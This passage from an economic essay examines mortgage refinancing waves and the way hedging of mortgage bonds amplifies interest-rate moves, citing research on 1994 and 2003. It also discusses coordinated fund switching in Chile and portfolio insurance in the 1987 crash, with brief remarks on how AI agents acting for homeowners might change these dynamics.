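Then rates rose and refinancing almost stopped. Statista, a data company, reports only $47 billion of refinancing in the first quarter of 2023, down more than 90 per cent from two years earlier. A short wave came in late 2025, when rates fell towards 6¼ per cent and people who had borrowed at around 7 per cent could save money by switching to a new loan. Applications to refinance rose by more than half in one week of September, though from a low level.

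Interest rates explain only part of this. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the share of borrowers paying more than the market rate accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in monthly prepayment. Adding how much borrowers owed relative to the value of their homes brings the figure to about half. The 2003 peak was higher than either measure would predict, and the researchers link it to unusually easy credit. But rates do seem to cause refinancing, because the relationship held when the researchers isolated the effect of surprise Federal Reserve decisions.

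### Why waves run out

A refinancing wave fades even if interest rates stay low. Suppose that 1,000 households could all gain from refinancing. Half are quick, with a 10 per cent chance of doing so each month, and half are slow, with a 1 per cent chance. In the first month, about 55 households refinance, or 5.5 per cent. After a year, about 140 quick households and 440 slow ones are left, and the share refinancing each month has dropped to about 3.2 per cent. The share falls because most of the quick households have already refinanced, even though no household has changed its behaviour.

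Danish records show a pattern similar to what mortgage investors call burnout. Refinancing was most frequent among households whose possible saving exceeded their threshold by about 1.25 percentage points. It was less frequent among those who could save even more, most of whom had already ignored several smaller savings. *Macroeconomic-Driven Prepayment Risk and the Valuation of Mortgage-Backed Securities* (Chernov, Dunn and Longstaff, 2017) describes something like burnout across the whole market when falling house prices, a recession or stricter lending makes borrowers in general less able to refinance.

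Homeowners who refinance then pay the lower rate, so they have no reason to refinance again until the market rate falls further. The response to a fall in rates therefore depends on past rates, which Berger and colleagues call path dependence. In their example, the rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent. Many borrowers would gain from refinancing if the rate had been at 3 per cent for years, but the fall would have little effect if the rate had recently been below 2 per cent, because most of them would already have a better loan.

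Falling rates quickly use up the supply of borrowers who could gain from refinancing. After a rise, the supply takes years to recover because people with low-rate loans keep them until they move house or need to borrow more. The opening example assumed ten million households paying 7.4 per cent. With the market rate at about that level in October 2026, the real number depends on how many people borrow before rates next fall. That number may be too small to produce a large wave, however promptly borrowers refinance.

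One wave of refinancing can also lead to another. Households that refinance in the same few months end up with similar rates, so if the market rate later falls by another point or so, they reach their thresholds for refinancing at about the same time again. Freddie Mac found that 16.6 per cent of refinancings in 2003 replaced a loan that was itself a refinancing less than a year old. In 2020, the figure was 10.1 per cent.

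### What delay does for the market

The delays that cost households money also spread refinancing over time. If the homeowners with the $4 trillion of loans in the opening example behaved like past American borrowers with a positive gap, they would prepay only about 2.5 per cent, or $100 billion, in the first month.

A simulation by Andersen and colleagues shows that inattention spreads refinancing over time, while the trouble of refinancing reduces the number of borrowers who do it. They took a sample of Danish borrowers, lowered the interest rate by 1.72 percentage points, enough to put 90 per cent of them past their thresholds, and held it there for three years. When the simulated borrowers followed the rule exactly, the full 90 per cent refinanced in the first quarter. When they paid attention but disliked the trouble, just over 60 per cent refinanced at once and nobody followed later.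 When they were inattentive, refinancing rose gradually over the three years.

The simulation kept the interest rate fixed, so it leaves out any effect of refinancing on rates, including the effect of investors' hedging. It also makes inattention look more regular than it is. Andersen and colleagues could explain the actual Danish waves much better when they let more households pay attention in some quarters than in others, and Danes searched online for refinancing terms more often in those same quarters. Part of each wave therefore came from people noticing at the same time, perhaps because they talked to one another. When households have been past their thresholds for years without noticing, a news story or an advertising campaign can alert them all at once.

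Past refinancing waves are an imperfect example of well-served households acting in lockstep. The waves were large even though most homeowners who could have refinanced in any given month did not, and some of those who did were making a mistake. An AI agent that removed homeowners' delays would also remove whatever protection those delays gave the market.

### Who pays for the slow borrowers' delay

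Investors keep collecting high interest from a household that fails to refinance. They know some borrowers are slow to do so and factor this into the rate they demand on new loans. Since American lenders generally charge quick and slow borrowers the same initial rate, the slow ones in effect pay part of the quick ones' interest.

*Refinancing Frictions, Mortgage Pricing and Redistribution* (Berger, Milbradt and colleagues, 2024) estimates the size of this subsidy with a model fitted to American loans from 2005 to 2017. The borrowers quickest to refinance started with the same rates as the slowest, but over time they paid about one percentage point less. If lenders could have told the two groups apart and charged them separately, the quickest would have paid 1.25 percentage points more than they did.

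The people who lose tend to be poorer and less educated. In Denmark, households with the least education, income or housing wealth got about half of the savings available to them from refinancing, while those with the most got about three-quarters. Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues found in *Refinancing Cross-Subsidies in the Mortgage Market* that poorer households and areas in the United Kingdom subsidized richer ones. Zhang (2023) points out that refinancing only to collect such a subsidy is also a loss to society.

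If everyone refinanced quickly, slow borrowers would no longer subsidize quick ones, but new mortgages would be more expensive. Berger and colleagues modelled a mortgage that refinances itself whenever rates fall. Investors would demand a starting rate about 1.1 percentage points higher, because they could no longer count on slow borrowers. The slowest borrowers would still pay 0.7 points less on average over the life of the loan, though they would have saved 1.2 points without the higher starting rate. Because the first payments would be larger, almost 20 per cent of borrowers would have to choose a smaller home.

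## How hedging by mortgage investors amplifies interest-rate moves

The second premise of the lockstep argument is that investors who hedge mortgage bonds push interest rates further in the direction they are already moving. Perli and Sack (2003), in *Does Mortgage Hedging Amplify Movements in Long-term Interest Rates?*, describe this as a common view among bond traders. Economists have tested it in several ways. Most found an effect, though they disagree about its size, and one group calls the effect a myth.

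### A loop that runs in both directions

Consider again the fund whose $100 million of mortgage bonds would lose $4 million if interest rates rose by one percentage point. It wants to risk only $2 million, so it has sold enough government bond futures to offset the other $2 million. Now suppose rates fall by half a point.

1. Refinancing becomes likelier, so investors expect their money back sooner, and the duration of the mortgage bonds drops from four to three.
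2. A one-point rise would now cost the fund $3 million on the mortgage bonds and still gain it $2 million on the futures. Its exposure is down to $1 million, which is below its target.
3. The fund buys back half of the futures. Other funds in the same position buy too, which raises the price of government bonds and so lowers their yields.
4. Mortgage rates tend to follow these yields down. Refinancing becomes likelier still, duration drops again, and the funds have more to buy.

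If rates rise by half a point instead, households keep their loans longer and duration grows from four to five. The fund's exposure is now $3 million, so it sells more futures, increasing its hedge by half. The selling pushes yields up, which makes refinancing even less attractive and lengthens duration further. In both cases the fund trades in the direction prices have just moved, although it has no view on where they will go next.

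The fund has to keep trading because borrowers can repay early. In *On Limiting the Retained Mortgage Portfolios of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, Jaffee (2005) calculates how a two-point change in market rates affects the value of a 30-year loan at 6 per cent. If rates rise to 8 per cent, each $100 of the loan is worth $81.80. If they fall to 4 per cent, the same payments would be worth $125.60 if they were certain to continue, but the borrower can refinance and repay the $100. The investor bears the loss when rates rise and gets little of the gain when they fall. This is negative convexity in terms of price. As a loan gets closer to being repaid, its price responds less to rates, so its duration is shorter.

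The effect is strongest when the market rate is close to the rate borrowers are paying, as Malz, Schaumburg and colleagues (2014) explain in *Convexity Event Risks in a Rising Interest Rate Environment*. A small change in rates then affects whether many households will refinance. The same change makes little difference to households whose loan rates are far below the market rate.

Duration changes before any household repays its loan, because investors revise their expectations on the day that rates move, while households may take months or years to refinance. Malkhozov, Mueller and colleagues (2016) point out in *Mortgage Risk and the Yield Curve* that a fall in rates leads only some households to refinance soon but shortens the duration of all outstanding mortgages, since each is now more likely to end early. The average duration of American mortgage bonds can drop by more than two years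 within six months.

Slow households therefore do not delay the hedging, but they do make it smaller, because investors who expect borrowers to refinance slowly reduce their estimates of duration by less. Faster borrowers, including those with AI agents, would strengthen the loop even before they refinanced.

Households don't offset the funds' hedging. When the duration of mortgage bonds falls, so does the duration of household mortgage debt, and a household that wanted to keep its exposure steady would sell bonds while the funds were buying them. But Malkhozov and colleagues found no relationship between the duration of mortgage bonds and the value of the bonds that households own. The funds have to buy from other professional investors instead, who want a better price for taking the other side.

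### Prudent mandates

The largest hedgers were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They guaranteed mortgage bonds for others and also borrowed money to buy mortgages and mortgage bonds for themselves. Perli and Sack put these holdings at $1.38 trillion at the end of 2002, when all American mortgage bonds totaled well over $4 trillion.

The two firms had good reason to hedge. Jaffee notes that they had to hold only $2.50 of capital for each $100 of these portfolios. If they had financed the 6 per cent loan with short-term debt, a two-point rise in rates would have cost them $18.20 per $100. With 30-year debt that they could not repay early, a two-point fall would have cost them $25.60. Either loss would have been several times their capital. Both firms therefore had guidelines that kept the duration of their assets close to that of their debts, so they had to trade whenever a move in rates changed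 the duration of their mortgages.

They did much of this with interest-rate swaps. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. Receiving the fixed rate is much like owning a bond, so an investor who needs more duration can sign a swap instead of buying government bonds. The effect on yields is similar.

The managers of these firms were delegates who looked after other people's money under prudent risk rules. Dealers, hedge funds, mortgage servicers (firms that collect borrowers' payments) and some property investment trusts also hedged their mortgage holdings. They all had to buy or sell at about the same time, without needing to copy or consult one another, because they watched the same interest rates and held similar bonds.

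Their mandates were looser in practice than this suggests. Jaffee found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hedged thoroughly against small, near-term moves in rates but did little about very large ones. Taxpayers would probably have borne the cost of those, because lenders assumed that the government would rescue the firms. Their regulator's stress tests also suggested that each had at times bet on the direction of rates instead of hedging steadily, which would have weakened the loop.

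An investor can also hedge by paying someone else to take the risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought many swaptions, which are options to enter a swap later at a rate fixed today. Seven large dealers told Federal Reserve staff in interviews that the two firms accounted for more than half of the demand for interest-rate options (cited in Duarte, 2006, *The Causal Effect of Mortgage Refinancing on Interest-Rate Volatility*).

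Swaptions spare the buyer from trading every time rates move, but the seller now loses when rates move sharply and has to trade to limit the loss. Kambhu and Mosser, in *The Effect of Interest Rate Options Hedging on Term-Structure Dynamics* (2001), found that the short-term behaviour of American yields changed from the 1990s in ways that appear connected to the growth of the options market. Perli and Sack note that a firm also passes risk to others when it lengthens its debts instead of selling bonds, since somebody has to buy the longer debt.

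### The loop gain

The strength of the loop depends on how much each round of hedging adds to the last. The loop gain, g, is the further change in interest rates, caused by hedging, per unit of change in rates. Suppose that some news moves rates by an amount s. Hedgers respond and move them by a further gs. That second move changes duration again, so hedgers trade again and add g²s, and so on:

total move = s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g)

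A shock of 50 basis points (half a percentage point) grows to 62.5 if g is 0.2 and to 100 if g is 0.5. The sum is finite only if g is below 1. At 1 or above, each round of hedging moves rates at least as much as the one before, and the move continues until something outside the formula changes. Other investors might decide that bonds had become far too cheap or expensive, or duration might stop changing because investors already expected nearly every borrower to refinance. Malkhozov and colleagues derive a series of the same form from a full model of the bond market, which likewise has a solution only if investors' dislike of risk stays below a certain level.

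The loop gain is the product of three quantities:

g = k × h × p

- k is the change in the duration of all mortgage bonds when rates move by one percentage point, expressed as the amount of ten-year bonds that would offset it;
- h is the share of this change that investors hedge;
- p is the change in rates, in percentage points, when hedgers buy or sell $1 billion of ten-year bonds.

Perli and Sack's figures for k averaged $231 billion in 2000 and $790 billion in the first five months of 2003. By late May 2003 k was $578 billion, so if all investors had hedged completely, a half-point fall in rates would have required them to add $289 billion of ten-year swaps. Not all of them did hedge completely, and h and p are hard to observe. For example, if investors had hedged a fifth of the change in early 2003 and each $100 billion of trading had moved rates by a tenth of a point, g would have been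 790 × 0.2 × 0.001, or about 0.16.

With the same hedgers and the same market, the loop gain in 2000 would have been only about 0.05, because k was much lower. The loop can therefore be almost absent for years and then become noticeable once many borrowers are close to refinancing. Malkhozov, Mueller and colleagues (2013) note in *Mortgage Hedging in Fixed Income Markets*, an earlier draft of their study, that the loop also disappears if hardly anyone hedges or if the market can easily absorb the trades.

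### What option prices showed from 1997 to 2003

Perli and Sack estimated the effect of hedging from how much interest rates swung over time. They reasoned that if hedging amplifies shocks, rates should swing more when mortgage duration is very sensitive to rates.

They used 330 weeks of data, from January 1997 to 23 May 2003. They measured the size of rate swings by the volatility implied by swaption prices, since these options are worth more when traders expect rates to move a lot. They compared this volatility with three measures of hedging pressure from a week earlier: the convexity of outstanding mortgage bonds (k in the formula above), the duration these bonds had lost because of possible prepayment, and the dollar amount of refinancing.

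Expected swings were larger when any of the three measures was high. The table shows the average amplification estimated for January to May 2003. The other columns are calculated with the formula for the total move.

| Measure of hedging pressure | Average amplification | Implied loop gain | Total move after a shock of 50 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity | 16% | 0.14 | 58 basis points |
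| Duration lost to prepayment | 22% | 0.18 | 61 basis points |
| Amount of refinancing | 28% | 0.22 | 64 basis points |

In their conclusion, Perli and Sack estimate that hedging amplified interest-rate moves by 16 to 30 per cent, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.14 to 0.23. These estimates cover a period of exceptionally heavy refinancing, so the average over many years would be lower.

They also describe the amplification as lasting only several months, but this is largely an assumption. They expected hedging to matter only in the short run, so they took the swings that traders expected over three months and removed the part that moved together with the swings expected over two years. This would also have removed any lasting effect of hedging. The estimates were larger when they skipped this step, and also when they used the actual volatility of rates instead of the volatility implied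 by options. Applied to early 2003, the estimates based on actual volatility give amplification of roughly 26 to 42 per cent, or a loop gain of about 0.2 to 0.3. Some of that extra volatility may have been unrelated to mortgages.

Swaption prices have another weakness as evidence. Mortgage investors buy more options during a refinancing wave, and this demand could raise option prices even if rates swung no more than usual. Perli and Sack reply that dealers could supply the extra options without raising prices if they didn't expect hedging to make rates more volatile. Their argument holds only if dealers can hedge the options cheaply and completely.

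Duarte tried to distinguish between these possibilities. In the traditional theory of mortgage bonds, other markets are so deep that hedging affects neither option prices nor interest rates. In a second theory, hedging raises only option prices, and in a third, it makes rates more volatile. Duarte first showed that a rise in refinancing predicts a rise in volatility even after controlling for the level of interest rates and the gap between long and short rates, which counts against the traditional theory. He then built a swaption-pricing model that includes refinancing. It predicted the later, actual volatility of rates better than a model without refinancing, so the effect was not limited to option prices. But its predictions were systematically off, and Duarte concluded that extra demand for options may also explain part of the pattern.

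Malkhozov and colleagues later found a similar link in government bond yields. Yields, especially on bonds of two to three years, were more volatile when mortgage bonds had more negative convexity. Changes in convexity helped to predict volatility, as one would expect if hedging caused it. But the volatility of longer-term yields also helped to predict convexity, so the influence probably runs both ways.

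### The sell-offs of 1994 and 2003

Two episodes of quickly rising yields are the standard examples of the loop. Between February and May 1994, the Federal Reserve raised its target for short-term interest rates by 1.25 percentage points. Long-term rates normally rise less than short-term ones when this happens, but this time they had already begun to rise in October 1993, and by May they were 1.33 points higher.

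Fernald, Keane and Mosser (1994), in *Mortgage Security Hedging and the Yield Curve*, proposed that hedging was partly responsible. Mortgage duration had grown unexpectedly as rates rose, and investors had sold government bonds, particularly ten-year ones, to compensate. The amounts were large enough to make this plausible. Duarte cites their estimate that dealers alone held more than $50 billion of mortgage bonds, when the government was issuing about $45 billion of new five- to ten-year bonds a quarter.

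Even so, Fernald and colleagues say only that hedging "may have magnified" the rise. They were explaining a single episode after the event, and there are other possible explanations. For instance, investors may have come to expect more inflation. Hanson, Lucca and Wright (2017), in *Rate-Amplifying Demand and the Excess Sensitivity of Long-Term Rates*, find that before 2000 long-term yields responded strongly to short-term ones and did not tend to reverse afterwards. That fits changing inflation expectations better than a temporary rush of selling, although it describes an average over almost three decades and not 1994 in particular.

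The second sell-off began in June 2003, a few weeks after the end of Perli and Sack's data. Rates had been unusually low, refinancing was at its peak, and mortgage duration was short. When yields rose, duration grew and hedgers had to sell. Malz and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York class both 1994 and 2003 as convexity events, their term for sell-offs amplified by mortgage hedging. They describe the 2003 rise in yields as about the same size as the one in 2013, but more abrupt. In 2013, the ten-year yield rose by 1.2 percentage points between early May and August.

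Interest rates swung more widely in these episodes, but there was no crisis. The studies report fast and costly moves, and none shows that hedging stopped the bond market from working. If the loop gain in the summer of 2003 was between 0.14 and 0.22, hedging would account for about 17 to 26 basis points of a 1.2-point rise, and the original news for the rest. Hedging's true share could be higher, because k may have changed a good deal as rates rose. In either case, hedging amplified a move that something else had started. Hedgeweek's *Investor Interest Report*, written for traders after a severe sell-off, says that mortgage hedging "simply exacerbates" sudden moves that start with economic data and other news.

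### Whether rates come back

If hedging pushed interest rates further than the news warranted, rates should later move part of the way back, and investors who bought bonds while yields were too high should earn unusually high returns.

Hanson (2014), in *Mortgage convexity*, and Malkhozov and colleagues looked for such returns. Both assume that professional bond traders can bear only so much risk. When mortgage duration grows, these traders are left with more exposure to interest rates than they want, and they accept it only if bonds become cheaper. Both studies found that long-term government bonds earned more after periods of long mortgage duration.

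Using monthly data from December 1989 to December 2012, Malkhozov and colleagues calculated that a typical change in mortgage duration (one standard deviation) alters the risk investors carry as much as adding or removing $368 billion of ten-year government bonds. When duration rose by that much, the return on a ten-year bond minus the return on a one-year bond was typically 3.81 percentage points higher over the following year than it would otherwise have been. A ten-year bond's price rises roughly 10% for each percentage point its yield falls, so this difference corresponds to a ten-year yield about 38 basis points higher at the start.

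This is a large effect, but it can be roughly checked against the Federal Reserve's bond buying, which began in late 2008 and aimed to lower long-term rates. Malkhozov and colleagues cite an estimate that the first round of buying lowered the ten-year yield by 91 basis points. That round removed about twice as much risk from the market as their typical duration change, so one such change would move the yield by about 45 basis points. They also found an effect of about 20 basis points on bonds that compensate investors for inflation, so changing expectations of inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

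The effect fades quickly. Half of a typical change in mortgage duration disappears within about four months, compared with 14 or 15 months for changes in inflation or economic growth. One reason is that refinancing waves run out, after which mortgage duration recovers. The study's model can explain the fading this way, though investors with spare money may also take advantage of the unusual prices.

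Hanson, Lucca and Wright measured the overshoot more directly. Between 1971 and 1999, a one-point rise in one-year yields came with a rise of 0.56 points in ten-year yields, whether they measured the changes over a day or a year. Between 2000 and 2019, the figure was 0.87 points over a day but only 0.23 over a year. In the later period, long-term yields evidently responded too strongly at first. After a month in which one-year yields rose by 100 basis points, ten-year yields were typically up by 66 basis points, and 36 of those basis points disappeared over the next six months.

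If hedging alone had caused the part that disappeared, the loop gain would have been 36/66, or about 0.55. This is best treated as a rough upper limit, because other factors also contributed. Hanson and colleagues tested three explanations and found support for two. One was mortgage refinancing, which had become a stronger influence as mortgage bonds grew from 21 to 33 per cent of the American bond market and households became more willing to refinance. The other was that some investors, particularly in mutual funds, assume that recent changes in interest rates will continue. They found little evidence that investors seeking higher yields were responsible. The same pattern appears in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, where the freely repayable 30-year mortgage is not the standard loan. Changes in American yields may have affected yields in those countries, but mortgages are unlikely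 to be the only cause.

These results are hard to reconcile. If $368 billion of extra duration raises yields by 38 basis points, then the $790 billion that a one-point rise would have added in early 2003 should have raised them by about another 80. That implies a loop gain of about 0.8, which would multiply every shock by five. That gain is far larger than Perli and Sack found and exceeds the ceiling of 0.55. Either part of the link between mortgage duration and later returns comes from something else that moves with duration, or the estimate from two decades of data does not apply to early 2003. The range of 0.14 to 0.23 depends on fewer assumptions about how markets price risk, so it is the better guide to how strong the loop has been, and 0.3 is a reasonable upper estimate.

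### The case against the loop

The most direct challenge is "The Myth of Convexity Spirals", a chapter by Bellicha, Lako, Stanton and Wallace in Bellicha (2016), *Essays in Mortgage Funding and Risk Management*. It disputes the statistics and the account of what investors do in both Hanson's 2014 study and the work of Malkhozov and colleagues.

The statistical objection is that the link between mortgage duration and later bond returns depends heavily on which years are included. Some of the link also comes from changes that Barclays, which supplied the duration estimates, made to its model during the period. Bellicha and her co-authors found no strong effect on returns over the following year when they used a duration measure that depends less on such models.

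This considerably weakens the estimate of 38 basis points, but it matters less for the studies that don't rely on Barclays's estimates. Perli and Sack found the largest amplification when they used the amount of refinancing, which comes from lenders' records, and Duarte also used refinancing. Hanson, Lucca and Wright repeated their test with the gap between the market mortgage rate and the average rate on outstanding mortgage bonds. This gap also predicted bond returns, but only after 2000, which leaves the complaint about the choice of years partly unanswered.

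The other objection is that few holders of mortgage bonds seem to trade as the loop requires, buying long-term government bonds, or something equivalent, when mortgage duration is short. Bellicha and her co-authors examined banks, insurers, mutual funds, foreign holders, the Federal Reserve, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Only life insurers, which held just 4 per cent of the bonds by 2016, and investors in Switzerland and the United Kingdom appeared to trade this way. Hedge funds and pension funds may do so too, but the researchers could not study them. Those two groups, together with households and non-profit organisations, held almost a quarter of the market in the late 1990s but less than a tenth after the 2008 financial crisis.

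A minority of hedgers can still move prices if the other investors don't change their positions. In the earlier illustration, hedging a fifth of the change in duration gave a loop gain of 0.16. Hedging with swaps also wouldn't show up in an investor's holdings of government bonds, which are what the researchers examined for banks, insurers and mutual funds. The main disagreement is about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which used swaps heavily. Malkhozov and colleagues report that the two firms' contracts averaged more than $1 trillion and peaked around 2003 and 2008, when mortgage duration had fallen sharply. This timing is consistent with the loop, but two peaks are weak evidence.

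### Who holds the bonds

If hedging causes the amplification, the effect should grow when hedgers hold more of the mortgage bonds and shrink when they hold fewer. American policy has unintentionally provided a test of this.

The mortgage portfolios of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac grew from about $200 billion in the 1990s to almost $1.6 trillion in 2003. By 2005, senior officials including Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, were asking Congress to limit the portfolios because of the danger to the financial system. Freddie Mac's chief executive, Richard Syron, objected that a limit would only move the mortgages, and the job of managing their risk, to other institutions, mostly banks with insured deposits. Jaffee, who supported the limit, also expected the dealers and investors who had taken the other side of the two firms' hedges to do the same for the new owners, in which case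 the hedging would have continued.

In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the government took control of both firms. Its rescue terms required each to shrink its portfolio by at least 10 per cent a year until it was below $250 billion. Together they would then hold less than a third of what they had held in 2003. They still had reason to hedge the remainder. In 2013 the FHFA Office of Inspector General estimated in *The Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises’ Challenges in Managing Interest Rate Risks* that they could lose nearly $2 billion if rates rose by one percentage point.

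The Federal Reserve had built up $1.7 trillion of mortgage bonds by the end of 2014. Unlike Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it does not try to keep its exposure to interest rates near a target, so it does not need to trade when the bonds' duration changes.

Malkhozov and colleagues found that mortgage duration predicted bond returns better as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's share of the market rose, and less well once the share began to fall in the mid-2000s. They had only yearly figures on that share, too few for a formal test. They could formally test the Federal Reserve's share, and found that duration had a significantly weaker effect on returns when that share was higher. This is what one would expect if hedging were the cause. But the Federal Reserve's share rose while it was holding short-term rates near zero and the economy was recovering from a deep recession, and either might have changed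 how bonds behaved.

Malz and colleagues report that hedging was muted when yields rose in 2013 and probably contributed only modestly to the rise. Conditions had seemed right for another convexity event, since rates had been at record lows and mortgage duration was about to lengthen considerably. But the Federal Reserve, which seldom hedges, held slightly more than 20 per cent of mortgage bonds by then, and a much larger share of those whose duration was most sensitive to rates. It had mostly bought bonds backed by new loans, whose rates were close to the market rate. Banks, foreign governments' funds and mutual funds that follow a bond index also seldom hedge. Malz and colleagues infer the muted hedging from market reports and the gradual pace of the rise, not from records of trades.

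By their reasoning, the bonds to watch in late 2026 are those backed by recent loans at around 7 per cent. The average mortgage rate was 7.4 per cent in October, and a one-point fall would greatly shorten the duration of these bonds. It would hardly affect bonds backed by the low-rate loans of 2020 and 2021, because those borrowers would still have nothing to gain from refinancing. How much hedging followed would depend on how many of the recent bonds exist and whether their owners hedge. Knowing who owns them would not be enough to predict the hedging, since two funds with the same bonds may manage them quite differently. Duarte had this difficulty even with the heavily studied years around 2003, because the portfolios of the investors who did the hedging were not public.

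## Other cases of delegated decisions moving markets together

Mortgage hedging enlarged moves in American interest rates but never stopped the bond market from working. Delegated decisions moved prices faster in three other cases and did far more damage in two of them. Chilean pension savers switched funds on one adviser's instructions, American fund managers sold shares by formula in October 1987, and British pension funds had to sell government bonds at the same time in September 2022.

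### Fund-switching emails in Chile

Chilean employees must pay 10 per cent of their wages into a personal pension account at a private company. Since 2002, each company has had to offer five funds, from A, which holds mostly shares, to E, which holds mostly Chilean bonds. Savers could move their money between funds as often as they liked.

In 2011, a firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began telling savers when to switch pension funds. For about $20 a year, subscribers received emails telling them, for example, to leave fund A for fund E, with little explanation. Aldunate, Da and colleagues (2023), in *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity*, counted 82 recommendations up to February 2020. By then the firm had 130,000 subscribers and 690,000 followers on Facebook. In the last six years of that period, 383,716 people, or about 4 per cent of savers,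 made transfers that matched its advice in direction and timing. They were younger and had smaller balances than other people who switched.

Together, small savers moved large sums. Da, Larrain and colleagues found in *Coordinated Noise Trading* that a recommendation typically moved between $1 billion and $5 billion, or 10 to 20 per cent of a fund's assets. A $2.5 billion switch between funds A and E meant trading about $395 million of Chilean shares, in a market that traded an average of $205 million a day.

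Across the first 15 recommendations, Chilean share prices moved about 1 per cent in the direction of the advice on the first day, relative to the world market. They stayed there for about eight trading days and returned to their starting level within 15. The firm tended to follow recent price trends, which might themselves have caused the move, so Da and colleagues estimated when it would have made similar recommendations between 2003 and 2006, before it existed. Prices showed no such pattern after those 17 dates. Bond prices barely responded to the real recommendations, probably because fund E kept 16 per cent of its assets in cash and could pay departing savers without selling much.

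The switches also affected people outside the pension system. Fund A invested about three-quarters of its money abroad, so a full switch between A and E required managers to trade almost $850 million worth of pesos. Aldunate and colleagues found that this moved the exchange rate by 0.59 per cent over a few days, which changed costs slightly for importers and exporters.

Followers gained little from the recommendations. Someone who followed every one from July 2011 to March 2014 would have earned 26.5 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent in fund A and 21 per cent in fund E. But hardly anyone had heard of the firm at the start, and its first recommendation happened to come just before a sharp fall in share prices. Da and colleagues calculate that someone who started with the fifth recommendation, in March 2012, would have done worse than either fund. In six of the eight years after 2012, followers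 earned less than fund A, although most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

*Evolución Y Desempeño Individual De Los Cambios De Fondos* (Fuentes Contreras, Hernández Fuentes and Salvo Cifuentes, 2022), a study by Chile's pension regulator, found that 72.3 per cent of all those who switched funds between 2014 and 2021 did worse than the default funds for their age, and 77.5 per cent did worse than if they had not switched. The second figure depends heavily on the period. An earlier count by the regulator, reported in *Effects of fund switches for Chilean pension members and their macroeconomic/financial impact* (Mosher and Antolin, 2020), put it at only 25.3 per cent.

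Chile is therefore evidence about how a common rule affects prices, but not about agents that serve their principals well. The episode was closer to a shared mistake, and some savers were imitating friends rather than subscribing themselves. But anyone who expected many others to switch had a rational reason to switch first. A request took effect after four working days, at the prices of the second day, and no fund had to move more than 5 per cent of its assets in a day. When requests exceeded the limit, the company processed them in the order they arrived. If savers asked to move 20 per cent of a fund, the last of them waited up to four extra days, while the others' trades moved prices against them. The published version of the study, *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (2018), concludes that these restrictions, which were meant to slow switching, made the flows worse.

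The authorities took a decade to end the practice. Mosher and Antolin, who were advising Chile's Financial Stability Council, suggested banning jumps between funds with very different risks, such as from A to E. The government had proposed a similar limit, Fund Pro reported, but Congress first regulated anyone giving mass advice on fund transfers. A law of April 2021 required them to join a register and post a guarantee, which Carey's *Effects on Pensions Regulation of Law No. 21,314* (2021) put at between about $20,700 and $2.5 million. Felices y Forrados could not meet the new capital requirements and closed that year. In 2023 a court found it guilty of false advertising and fined it about $40,000. The firm was appealing the ruling that November.

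Transfers then fell steeply. Savers made a record 1.93 million transfers in May 2021 alone, according to the Chilean social security research group CIEDESS (2024), but only 1.6 million in all of 2022 (CIEDESS, *Boletín de Traspasos, Panorama 2022*, 2023). The new rules were probably not the only reason, since CIEDESS also links the earlier peak to the pandemic and political uncertainty.

Chile has since decided to stop letting savers choose the fund for their compulsory savings. From 1 April 2027, these savings will go into one of at least ten funds according to the saver's age (Subsecretaría de Previsión Social, *Nota Tecnica Reforma de Pensiones Ley N°21.735*, 2025). Savers will still choose where to put voluntary savings. The change prevents mass switching of compulsory savings, but it also stops a saver with a good reason from moving them. Under the law, managers are also judged against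 a reference portfolio for each age group, which gives them a reason to hold similar investments.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

An investor who wants to limit her losses on shares can buy a put option, which gives her the right to sell at a fixed price. Portfolio insurance imitated a put with a trading formula. The manager sold some of the client's shares, or futures on a share index, when the market fell and bought them back when it rose. If the fall continued, the client would be mostly out of shares before losses reached the limit. The formula could protect any one client if someone would buy at close to the last price, but it could not protect every investor at once, because each sale needed a buyer.

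President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) to study the crash that followed. Its report is usually called the Brady Report, after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. According to a member's later account, *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (stories.finance), the task force found that managers were applying such formulas to between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, or 2 to 3 per cent of an American stock market worth roughly $3 trillion.

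Share prices fell by about 10 per cent in the three days to Friday 16 October 1987. The Brady report calculated that portfolio insurers' formulas then required at least $12 billion of sales, but that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, other traders could work out that at least $8 billion of selling was still to come, and some sold first. On Monday, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. Insurers sold about $6 billion that day, including about $4 billion through futures. The report concluded that portfolio insurance had worsened the crash both directly and indirectly (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

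But $6 billion was only about 0.2 per cent of the market's value. In Chile, a typical switch involved about 0.5 per cent of the shares available for trading, and prices moved by 1 per cent. At that rate, the insurers' sales would have lowered American prices by less than half a per cent.

Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland offered an explanation in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990). In their model, a few investors have information about what shares are worth, a few others know how much of the selling is mechanical, and most see only the price. When portfolio insurers sell and the price drops, investors who see only the price suspect that somebody has bad news, so they lower their own estimates of what the shares are worth. As a result, the people who would normally absorb the sales hold back just when the insurers need buyers.

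This confusion can greatly increase the loop gain. By the Brady report's figures, each 1 per cent fall called for about $1.2 billion of sales. The price effects in the following example are invented. If buyers recognise the sales as mechanical and each $1 billion lowers prices by 0.05 per cent, the loop gain is 0.06, and bad news that would by itself lower prices by 5 per cent lowers them by 5.3 per cent. If buyers mistake the sales for news and each $1 billion lowers prices by 0.6 per cent, the loop gain is 0.72, and the same bad news lowers prices by about 18 per cent. The amount of insurance is the same in both cases. In the model, the loop can also become strong enough for the price to jump to a much lower level, where investors finally judge that shares are cheap.

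If Gennotte and Leland are right, announcing mechanical sales in advance would substantially limit the price falls they cause. Leland had a stake in this conclusion because he co-founded the firm that invented portfolio insurance. The model also shows only that a small amount of hedging could cause a crash, not that it did so in 1987.

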